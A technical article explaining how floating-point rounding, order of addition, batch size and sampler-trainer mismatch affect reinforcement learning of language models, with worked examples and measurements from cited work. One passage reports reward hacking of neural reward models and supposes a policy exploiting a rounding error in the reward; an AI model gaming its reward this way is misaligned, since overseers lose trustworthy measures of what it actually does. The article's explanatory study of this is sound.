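# Numerical nondeterminism in reward and loss computation, and its effect on reinforcement learning

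## Rounding, the order of addition, and the steps of reinforcement learning

Numerical nondeterminism occurs when the same mathematical calculation produces different results. It happens because computers round numbers, and the effect of the rounding depends on the order of the operations and the hardware that runs them. The differences are usually tiny, and most software tolerates them.

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to rounding error. In each step, a language model generates responses to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each response a number, called the reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define it, to make high-scoring responses more likely. The adjusted model generates the responses for the next step. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of 10,400 steps. Rounding error enters every step at several points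 and can grow at some of them.

### How computers store numbers

Most numerical software uses floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fixed number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a decimal example of rounding in a format that keeps three digits. Both 1230 and 23.4 fit, but their exact sum, 1253.4, needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250. The missing 3.4 is the rounding error, and no later operation can recover it.

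Three formats matter in the training of language models.

| | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| Exponent bits | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Significant binary digits | 24 | 11 | 8 |
| Largest number | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| Smallest positive number at full precision | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ |
| Next number above 1 | 1.00000012 | 1.000977 | 1.007812 |
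| Spacing at 256 | 0.00003 | 0.25 | 2 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently between precision and range. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that FP16 is more precise but has a narrow range, so very small gradients can round to zero. Engineers prevent this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. BF16 is less precise, but it has the range of FP32 and doesn't need this step, which is why it became the standard for training large models.

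The gap between neighbouring storable numbers is the spacing. For BF16 it is

$$\text{spacing}(x)=2^{\lfloor \log_2 |x| \rfloor-7}$$

where $x$ is the number and the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. For FP16 the 7 becomes 10, and for FP32 it becomes 23. The BF16 spacing is therefore about 0.0078 at 1 and about 0.0005 at 0.1. Relative to the number itself, the spacing stays between 1/256 and 1/128. Rounding to the nearest storable number makes an error of at most half the spacing, or roughly 0.4% of the number. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give a simple example. FP32 stores the value 1.00012 with an error in the eighth decimal place, while FP16 and BF16 both store it as exactly 1.

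Training systems do most of their arithmetic in BF16 but keep some sensitive operations, such as normalisation and certain long sums, in higher precision. The 0.4% limit applies to a single rounding. The error in a finished result can be smaller or larger, depending on how many roundings come before it and whether they cancel.

### Why the order of addition matters

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition is not associative, so (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c).

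Near 256, BF16 numbers are spaced 2 apart, so the format can store 256 and 258 but not 257. The exact sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between them, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to the neighbour whose last stored binary digit is 0, which here is 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again for the same reason, so (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256. Adding the two 1s first gives exactly 2, so 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258.

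The discrepancy grows with the length of the sum. Adding a thousand ones to a BF16 running total, one at a time, gives 256, because the total stops increasing there. Adding them in ten groups of a hundred and then summing the groups gives exactly 1000, because BF16 can store every intermediate total. Practical software avoids such a large error by keeping running totals in FP32, but rounding still causes smaller discrepancies.

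The order of addition changes the result more often at lower precision. Yuan and colleagues add 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in two orders. The results are identical in FP32 but differ in BF16, where half the spacing between representable numbers just above 1 is about 0.0039. Each small number is below this threshold, so adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1. Adding the small numbers together first gives 0.0043, which is enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Higher precision does not remove the effect. Thinking Machines Lab took four numbers from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, along with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders using Python's standard 64-bit floating-point numbers. The exact sum is zero, but the additions produced 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

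A language model computes almost everything from long sums, and the order of addition in those sums can change. A GPU, the processor on which such models usually run, splits a long sum into pieces, adds the pieces in parallel and then combines the partial totals. The split depends on the kernel, the small program that performs one operation on the GPU. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* that common frameworks choose kernels while they run, according to the hardware, the number format and the amount of work. The candidate kernels all implement the same formula, but they often add in different orders.

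### Error, variation and disagreement

The word "nondeterminism" often covers several distinct problems, and a cure for one can leave the others untouched.

Rounding error is the difference between the computed result and the exact one. It can be present even when every run gives the same result. For example, a program that always evaluates (256 + 1) + 1 from left to right in BF16 returns 256 every time, although the exact sum is 258.

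Run-to-run variation means that a program returns different results when it is run again on the same inputs. One cause is atomic addition, in which parallel processors add their contributions to a shared total in whatever order they finish. The forward pass of a language model (the computation from text to token probabilities) typically contains no atomic additions, so Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common view that they cause the models' variable answers. In its test, a GPU multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times and produced identical bits each time. Users still see variation because the server processes each request alongside a changing number of others, and ordinary kernels lack batch invariance, the property that an input's result does not depend on which other inputs share its batch.

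Two programs can disagree even when each is perfectly repeatable. One adds from left to right and always gets 256, while another adds the small numbers first and always gets 258. Reinforcement learning also uses two programs. A sampler, such as vLLM or SGLang, generates the responses, and a trainer, such as FSDP or Megatron, recomputes the probabilities and updates the weights. The sampler produces tokens one at a time while the trainer processes a whole response in parallel, so they group their additions differently. A training-inference mismatch occurs when the two give the same token different probabilities under nominally the same weights.

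A repeatable sampler can still disagree with the trainer, but repeatability is a precondition for agreement. Thinking Machines Lab could match its trainer to its sampler bit for bit only after making the sampler repeatable. Fixing the order of addition can then remove the disagreement. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* traces one form of disagreement to matrix multiplications that the sampler and the trainer split over different numbers of GPUs. Kernels that enforce a single order of addition within and across GPUs reduced the divergence between vLLM, the sampler, and FSDP, the trainer, to zero. Both programs still round, so their matching results can still differ from the exact answer.

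### Noise and bias

Errors also differ in whether they cancel. Here, noise means error with a mean of zero, and bias means error with a consistent sign. The sum of $n$ independent errors of typical size $s$ and mean zero is typically about $\sqrt{n}\,s$. If the errors all have the same sign, the sum is about $n\,s$, which for a million errors is a thousand times larger.

Rounding can introduce a bias that is too small to notice in any single token but survives averaging over many. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) first treats rounding as noise, a common assumption because a sum is about as likely to round up as down, and estimates how error builds up through the 28 layers of a small model. But when Hugging Face evaluated the same weights in FP32 and in BF16 and compared the tokens' log-probabilities, the mean gap was −0.0105. The typical absolute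 gap was 0.076 and the standard deviation was 0.149. Pure noise with that standard deviation, averaged over 10,000 independent tokens, would come to about 0.0015 in either direction. This comparison is rough, because tokens in one response are not independent.

The running total that sticks at 256 is rounded down every time, so its error is pure bias. The bias comes from repeating the same operation in the same situation, not from the rounding rule, which doesn't favour smaller numbers. A training loop also repeats operations this way.

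### One step of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The policy is the rule that assigns these probabilities, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ gives to the response $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.

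A training step begins when the sampler draws several responses to each prompt, choosing every token at random according to its probability. DeepSeek-AI drew 16 responses to each question for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of its model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. A rule can then score the responses, for instance by checking a mathematical answer against a reference. In *DeepSeek-R1*, a correct answer received 1 and a wrong one 0, with a separate reward for format. For open-ended tasks, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained on preferences between responses.

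The purpose of the remaining steps is to raise the expected reward. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change the weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected reward, $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts $x$ and the responses $y$ drawn from the policy for each prompt. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $y$ more likely. The advantage $A(x,y)=R(x,y)-B(x)$ is the reward $R$ minus a baseline $B$ that depends only on the prompt. Training makes responses with rewards above the baseline more likely and the rest less likely.

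Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the estimate and leaves its average unchanged. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is zero because that sum is always 1. This argument requires the responses to come from the same policy whose gradient the trainer computes. Qi and colleagues point out that in practice the responses come from the sampler's policy, $\mu$, and that the gradient is biased if training ignores the difference. The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by an importance weight, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$.

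Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method in most of the cases that follow, takes its baseline from the group of responses to the same prompt:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{\sigma_r+\delta},\qquad \bar{r}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

In this formula, $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward, and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The small positive constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero (*OR Else*, 2026), though some presentations omit it. Every token of a response receives the same advantage. If 8 of 16 responses are correct, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +3.9 and that of each other response is about −0.26. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this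 as a built-in bias toward questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Some variants, including the one Qi and colleagues use, don't divide by $\sigma_r$ for that reason.

The trainer now recomputes the probability of every token. For each position, the model produces one raw score $z_v$ per vocabulary entry $v$, and the log-probability of the chosen token $a$ is $z_a-\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$. In the model that Hugging Face studied, the sum has 151,936 terms, and each score is computed through 28 layers of rounded arithmetic.

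From these values the trainer forms the probability ratio for token $t$ of response $i$:

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})}=\exp\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})\big)$$

where $y_{i,t}$ is the token, $y_{i,<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that the method takes as having generated the response. A ratio is necessary because training reuses data. DeepSeek-AI generated 8,192 responses at once, split them into 16 batches of 512 and updated the weights after each batch. By the last batch, the policy was 15 updates ahead of the one that had produced the responses.

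Implementations differ in where they get the denominator. Some recompute it with the trainer, using the older weights. The ratio then starts at 1, apart from any variation within the trainer. The mismatch remains, because the responses came from the sampler, but the ratio does not show it. Others use the value that the sampler recorded, as Hugging Face did. The mismatch then enters the ratio directly and cannot be distinguished from a change in the policy.

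A large ratio means that the policy has already moved a long way on a token. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced clipping to stop it from going further, and GRPO adopted the rule. At the level of tokens, following the form in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), the loss that the trainer minimises is

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

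with $T_i$ the number of tokens in response $i$ and $\varepsilon$ the width of the permitted range. The function clip replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest limit. Many versions, DeepSeek-AI's among them, add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2. A token's gradient is zero once its ratio exceeds 1.2 if its advantage is positive, or falls below 0.8 if its advantage is negative. Clipping is one-sided, so if the policy has moved in the unrewarded direction, the gradient remains and can reverse the move. Wherever clipping does not apply, the token contributes $-A_i\,\rho_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,\,y_{i,<t})$ to the gradient, before averaging.

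Practitioners kept the clipping rule because it did well in the original experiments. Schulman and colleagues trained on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while training with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, largely because of one task. The right clipping width varies. In one stage of training, DeepSeek-AI set $\varepsilon$ to 10 because lower values had cut off the gradients of too many tokens. The lower limit is then −9, and a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, so tokens with negative advantages are never clipped.

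The optimiser then uses the gradient to update the master weights, an FP32 copy of the model. The usual optimiser, Adam, rescales each gradient by its recent size, so one update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, which is often about one millionth. The last operation copies the weights to the sampler, commonly rounding them to BF16, and the next step starts by sampling from this copy.

### Where a small error can become large

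Most of this arithmetic leaves the size of an error roughly unchanged, but four operations in the loop, and the loop itself, can amplify it.

A tiny numerical change can flip the outcome of a comparison when the two values are nearly equal. Yuan and colleagues ran a model that always takes the most probable token and recorded where two runs of the same prompt diverged. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The runs therefore chose different words, and everything after that point had a different context. The random draw and clipping in reinforcement learning also involve comparisons. Mixture-of-experts models also compare scores to choose the few highest-scoring sub-networks that will process each token.

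The GRPO advantage can amplify rounding error because it is computed by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When those rewards differ only by rounding error, the standard deviation is similarly small, and the advantage can be as large as it would be for a real difference in quality.

The probability ratio is the exponential of a difference in log-probabilities, so an error of 0.01 in a log-probability changes the ratio by about 1%, which is harmless. An error of 0.2 changes it by 22%, enough to cross a clipping limit of 1.2 even if the policy hasn't changed. The effect is stronger for importance weights over whole responses, because the tokens' log errors add up before the exponential is taken. Over 1,000 tokens, independent errors of 0.01 typically change the weight by a factor of about 1.4. If each error is −0.01, the weight shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of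 its proper value. Errors that average zero can also bias the ratio, because a positive error raises it more than an equal negative error lowers it. If such errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.149, the average ratio is about 1% too high.

A rounding threshold has the opposite effect, suppressing a change until it is large enough. An FP32 weight that starts at 1 rounds to 1 in BF16 until it has grown by about 0.0039, which is thousands of times the size of a typical update.

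Finally, in reinforcement learning the updated policy generates the next training examples, so an error in one update can affect the next batch. In ordinary supervised training, the examples are fixed in advance. An error that makes some kind of response slightly more frequent also changes which responses are rewarded, the group averages and the direction of the next gradient. Errors with a consistent sign can accumulate over many steps, while zero-mean errors may cancel out, though a comparison can make one of them permanent.

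Feedback also makes the source of a consistent error important. Training pushes the policy towards whatever raises the measured reward, an effect called optimisation pressure. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises that reward in ways that do not serve the goal the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek-AI had observed reward hacking of neural reward models in large-scale training, so it scored reasoning tasks with rules and used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last stage. An arithmetic error that favours one kind of response could also be exploited if the error is part of the reward and the policy can reliably produce such responses.

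## One prompt, many outputs: how batch size changes what a model generates

In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. He set the temperature to zero, so the model always took the most probable next token (greedy decoding). The responses should have been identical, but he got 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

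All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 with "New York City". When the company repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else the server is processing, all 1,000 responses were identical.

### How server load reaches the arithmetic

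Yuan and colleagues attribute such variation to the order in which a GPU's threads finish, an explanation that would require atomic additions. Thinking Machines Lab rejects that explanation and gives two reasons why generating text rarely needs atomic additions. A batch usually contains many independent sums, so each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. When there are too few sums to keep every core busy, a kernel can split each sum into pieces and combine the partial totals in a fixed order, with little loss of speed.

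Thread order matters more in training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's technical report on a later model family, traces run-to-run variation mainly to the backward pass, which computes the gradients. One source was the atomic additions in attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens. DeepSeek-AI gave each core its own buffer, then added the buffers in a fixed order.

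Generation can also vary when the same computation is repeated. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) found that on Nvidia's GH200 processors, two runs of the same computation gave bitwise identical results at only 30% of token positions. The cause was an attention kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library. Disabling that kernel made reruns identical, but PyTorch's deterministic mode did not help.

In the Feynman test, the cause was batch size. A server groups waiting requests into a batch and computes one token for each at a time, so batch size depends on the load. With 200 requests, a kernel can give each core a whole sum, but with only four, most cores would be idle. The kernel therefore splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial totals, which groups the same numbers differently.

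Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this by multiplying the first row of a matrix by a second matrix, once alone and once together with the other 2,047 rows. Mathematically, the other rows don't affect the first row's result. The two results differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms were as large as a million. Each calculation gave the same result every time it was repeated.

In reinforcement learning, each response is batched mostly with other training responses. Short responses finish first, and *DeepSeek-V4* notes that this leaves a long final stretch of small batches. The batch size can therefore change many times while a single long response is being generated.

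### How one digit changes the text

The initial change can be small, as in the case where Yuan and colleagues saw two runs split between "know" and "have". In the first run, "know" was 49.75/43.91 = 1.133 times as probable as "have". A token's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its score, so the two scores differed by ln 1.133 = 0.125, which is the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32. In the second run, the two tokens were equally probable. The probabilities of the next three candidates are also consistent with the score of "know" dropping one BF16 step relative to the other scores, while the gaps between those scores stayed the same. A much smaller change in the underlying sum can cause such a step if the sum lies near the midpoint between two BF16 numbers.

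In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly two texts separate after such a flip. They ran 350 requests through an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one at a time, then again on a server receiving six requests per second, and compared the 512-token responses. The two responses to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs matched for almost no tokens before differing again.

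Long responses are more likely to change because they contain more close comparisons. If each token had an independent 1-in-500 chance of flipping, about 82% of 100-token responses and 14% of 1,000-token responses would be unaffected.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities themselves. They ran ten questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, 50 times each in batches with other questions, using four models and four types of processor. Most probabilities hardly changed, but about 1% varied by around 5 percentage points. The variation was large for tokens with probabilities between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 and negligible near 0 and 1.

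The raw scores varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from converting scores into probabilities. With two candidates whose scores differ by $d$, the probability of the first is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad \Delta p\approx p(1-p)\,\Delta d$$

A change of 0.125 in $d$ moves a probability of 0.5 by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1 percentage points. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They infer that models differ in sensitivity because of their token probabilities and response lengths.

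These shifts also matter when the sampler draws tokens at random, as it does in reinforcement learning. If the probability of one of two candidate tokens changes by 3 percentage points, about 3% of draws give a different token, even with the same random numbers.

The evidence on batch size conflicts. Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found more in smaller ones. Their different setups could explain this. Fu and colleagues used a single GPU and changed the accompanying prompts, while Yuan and colleagues used two or four GPUs.

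### How far accuracy and length move

Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on benchmark results. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with greedy decoding in 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to reason at length, on the 30 competition problems of AIME'24.

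| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME'24 | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of response length (tokens) | 9,190 | 5,990 | 0 |

The paper's abstract reports these results as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens. These figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger.

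The test's small size explains much of the effect on accuracy. With only 30 problems, each counts for 3.3 percentage points, and the share of heads in 30 tosses of a fair coin also has a standard deviation of about 9 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points in BF16, but its responses still differed across set-ups on more than 90% of the problems, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

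Averaging over random samples also reduces the effect. The BF16 standard deviation across set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 samples per AIME problem to 0.37 with 64. With 64 samples, the FP32 standard deviation was higher, at 0.74, so ordinary sampling noise probably accounted for most of the remaining variation.

Server load alone can change many of a model's responses while leaving its average score almost the same. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The gains and losses nearly cancelled, as they would if rounding acted as noise.

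### Fixing the order of addition

Higher precision makes flips rarer, even though the order of operations can still vary. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but computes in FP32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of examples diverged.

Batch-invariant kernels remove the cause. To build them, Thinking Machines Lab had to change three operations:

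- **Normalisation** rescales the numbers that represent a token, using a sum over them. The kernel always gives the whole sum to one core, even if other cores are idle.
- **Matrix multiplication** divides its output into tiles, and one core computes all the sums in each tile. The kernel uses the same configuration for every batch size. This can waste capacity, since a 1,024 × 1,024 output in tiles of 128 × 128 occupies only 64 cores.
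- **Attention** adds over all the earlier tokens, so its sums can be too long for one core. The kernel splits them into pieces of fixed size. For 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel that needs four pieces makes each 250 long, and at another load it may choose a different number. The batch-invariant kernel always makes three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

DeepSeek-AI chose a different design for attention, with two kernels that add numbers in the same order. One keeps each response on a single core, and the other spreads a response over several cores. The server can therefore switch between them without changing the result, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes the overhead as negligible.

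Even when every kernel is invariant, a model's output can change with the batch if the server uses the batch to choose between kernels, because two invariant kernels can round differently. Xin and colleagues built a system, Detent, that keeps this choice fixed. It analyses the program that selects the kernels and finds the smallest set of values that must stay constant. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on four GPUs, fixing six values was enough.

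### The cost in speed

Thinking Machines Lab's server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short responses with ordinary kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant ones. Improvements to attention reduced this to 42 seconds, which is 62% longer than with ordinary kernels. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), from LMSYS, the organisation behind the SGLang sampler, reports an average slowdown of 34% for its two faster versions on workloads typical of reinforcement learning.

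Gond and colleagues show that one request for a repeatable result can slow every request in its batch. Eleven ordinary requests ran at a combined 931 tokens per second. When one of them required a repeatable result, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the combined speed fell to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary kernels and periodically recomputes the latest tokens in a batch of fixed shape. If a token differs, the system returns to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed a correction.

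LLM-42 suits servers where few requests need repeatable results. In reinforcement learning, every response may need them. When every request did, Xin and colleagues measured a median response time for LLM-42 about four to five times that of Detent. Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving. The built-in deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long, though some of the largest slowdowns occurred on overloaded servers with growing queues. Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. In one test, settings tuned for a different kind of request made it about four times slower.

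### Different numbers of GPUs

Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same result when the number of GPUs changes. Large models often use tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix among several GPUs. Some matrices are split so that each GPU computes different outputs, which is harmless. Others are split so that each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs must then add their partial totals.

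Suppose a sum has eight terms. One GPU working from left to right adds the second term to the first, then the third to the result, and so on. Two GPUs add terms 1 to 4 and 5 to 8 separately and then combine the two totals. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* uses a binary tree instead:

$$\big((x_1+x_2)+(x_3+x_4)\big)+\big((x_5+x_6)+(x_7+x_8)\big)$$

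The additions are the same whether one GPU computes the whole tree, two compute half each, or four compute one pair each.

The paper tested Qwen3-8B on AIME'24 problems in 12 set-ups, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. Ordinary kernels gave an average of 12 different responses per problem, batch-invariant kernels gave 7.87, and adding the tree reduced this to one. The batch-invariant kernels alone were consistent across batch sizes on one or two GPUs, but not on four or eight. Two GPUs are consistent because they have only two partial totals to combine, and a + b equals b + a even in floating-point arithmetic. In a separate test on four GPUs, the complete method took 22% to 63% longer than ordinary BF16 generation.

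### Matching the sampler and the trainer

Engineers have usually matched the trainer to a repeatable sampler by giving both programs the same kernels. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes how the teams behind vLLM and the trainer TorchTitan checked every kernel call in the forward pass, imported vLLM's kernels into TorchTitan, and wrote the matching gradient computations. LMSYS's *Power Up FSDP2 as a Flexible Training Backend for Miles* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for SGLang and FSDP. DeepSeek-AI designed its kernels to produce bitwise identical results in pre-training, later training and generation.

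A training run can be reproducible even when the sampler and trainer don't agree exactly. LMSYS trained Qwen3-8B twice and got identical curves, which also required a repeatable backward pass and fixed communication between GPUs. It had not yet matched the sampler to the trainer.

The standard measure of disagreement in these experiments is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the sampler's policy $\mu$ and the trainer's policy $\pi$:

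$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\big[\log\mu(a)-\log\pi(a)\big]$$

where $a$ is a token drawn by the sampler. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For small differences it is about half the variance of the log-probability gap, so a value of 0.001 corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.045, or 4 to 5% in the probability ratio.

Thinking Machines Lab made three training runs on mathematics problems, each starting from a Qwen 2.5-VL model and allowing responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The first run did not correct for the mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. Its reward collapsed partway through, and both the loss and the sampler-trainer divergence spiked around step 318. The second run used importance weights to correct for the mismatch. Training was smooth, and the divergence stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes. In the third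 run, the sampler and trainer agreed bit for bit, so the divergence was zero throughout, and training was again smooth.

The spike and the collapse happened at about the same time, so their timing does not show which caused the other. The zero-mismatch run is stronger evidence that the mismatch contributed. That run does not show that training works better with exact agreement than with importance weights, since both prevented the collapse.

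Other groups have found similar benefits. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GSM8K. It reached a higher reward within 100 steps when the sampler and trainer matched, but that run was 2.4 times slower. In the tree-based experiment, a model of the same size finished with 60% of answers correct using ordinary kernels, 68% using batch-invariant kernels and 73% using the full method, which had zero divergence.

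Xin and colleagues saw a collapse like the one at Thinking Machines Lab when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO in BF16, following a recipe from Qi and colleagues. With ordinary kernels, the average reward fell from 0.733 at step 299 to 0.436 at step 500, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29.2% to 8.5%. With Detent's kernels in both programs, the divergence stayed at zero through step 600 and the reward reached 0.843, but the run took 1.18 times as long per token.

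The collapses are much larger than the changes in benchmark accuracy that load alone produced, which suggests that the training loop amplified the mismatch. But Thinking Machines Lab and Xin et al. each report only one run per condition, and two runs that differ only in their random draws can end with different rewards. New kernels can also change both the rounding inside the trainer and the trainer's agreement with the sampler. Later experiments with a system called VeXact address this complication more directly.

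## Reward scores that change when they are recomputed

Rounding can change the reward for an identical response, by an amount that depends on where the reward comes from. Reward models and language-model judges are neural networks, so their outputs can vary with batch size and precision. A program that checks answers usually returns the same verdict every time. Running time, which some coding tasks use as a reward, varies mainly for physical reasons.

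### Reward models that store scores in BF16

A reward model often computes its score in the same number format as the rest of the network. The example code from Skywork, a developer of open reward models, loads one in BF16. The four scores Skywork prints for its examples (4.59375, −18.125, 13.6875 and −9.1875) can all be represented exactly in BF16.

Between 4 and 8, BF16 numbers are 0.03125 apart. The two nearest to 5.3 are 5.28125 and 5.3125, and the midpoint between them is 5.296875. Four scores in this region round as follows:

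| Score before rounding | Score in BF16 |
|---|---|
| 5.296 | 5.28125 |
| 5.298 | 5.3125 |
| 5.300 | 5.3125 |
| 5.312 | 5.3125 |

The scores 5.300 and 5.312 become equal. The scores 5.296 and 5.298 were six times closer together, but they end up 0.03125 apart.

Developers usually train reward models on pairs of responses, using the Bradley–Terry formula to turn two scores into a preference:

$$P(\text{first response preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

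A gap of 0.002 corresponds to a preference of 50.05%, and a gap of 0.03125 to 50.8%. Both are close to 50%, so the rounding has little effect on a method that uses the preference itself.

Rounding matters more to a method that uses only the order of the scores. Rounding once at the end cannot reverse two scores, but it can make them equal. If two scores differ by $d$, less than the spacing $s$ between storable numbers, and their position relative to those numbers is random, they tie with probability $1-d/s$. With $s = 0.03125$, that probability is 62% for a gap of 0.012 and 94% for a gap of 0.002. Scores that don't tie end up $s$ apart, so the rounded gap is correct on average.

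Best-of-n selection generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If several responses tie for the highest score, software that returns the first maximum chooses by their order in the list. This loses little quality, because the tied scores differed by at most one rounding step before they were rounded. GRPO is more sensitive to small score differences, since it can divide them by an equally small standard deviation.

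BF16 rounds larger scores more coarsely. Near −18, adjacent values are 0.125 apart, and a score difference of that size corresponds to a preference of 53.1% under the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula uses only differences, so adding 20 to a set of scores near zero would leave the preferences unchanged but make BF16 rounding coarser. Converting a finished BF16 score to FP32 does not restore the lost detail, so the last layer has to compute the score in higher precision.

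Rounding also makes ties harder to interpret. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test of reward models, includes a category called Ties for questions with several correct answers. A good reward model should score these answers similarly, but scores that are equal in BF16 may have differed before rounding.

### How far a score can move

Errors in earlier layers can move a score by more than one step and can reverse the order of two responses. Few published measurements show how often this happens in reward models. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes batch size as a user setting in the standard RewardBench tool. Two people who choose different batch sizes can therefore score the same responses with different kernels.

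The largest reported change in a reward score probably came from a software fault. In *Interpretation of scores*, a discussion on Hugging Face, a user scored two responses with Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, with and without a faster implementation of attention. One score changed from −21.125 to 1.07, far more than rounding would normally explain. Skywork's instructions warn that one attention implementation can seriously degrade this model.

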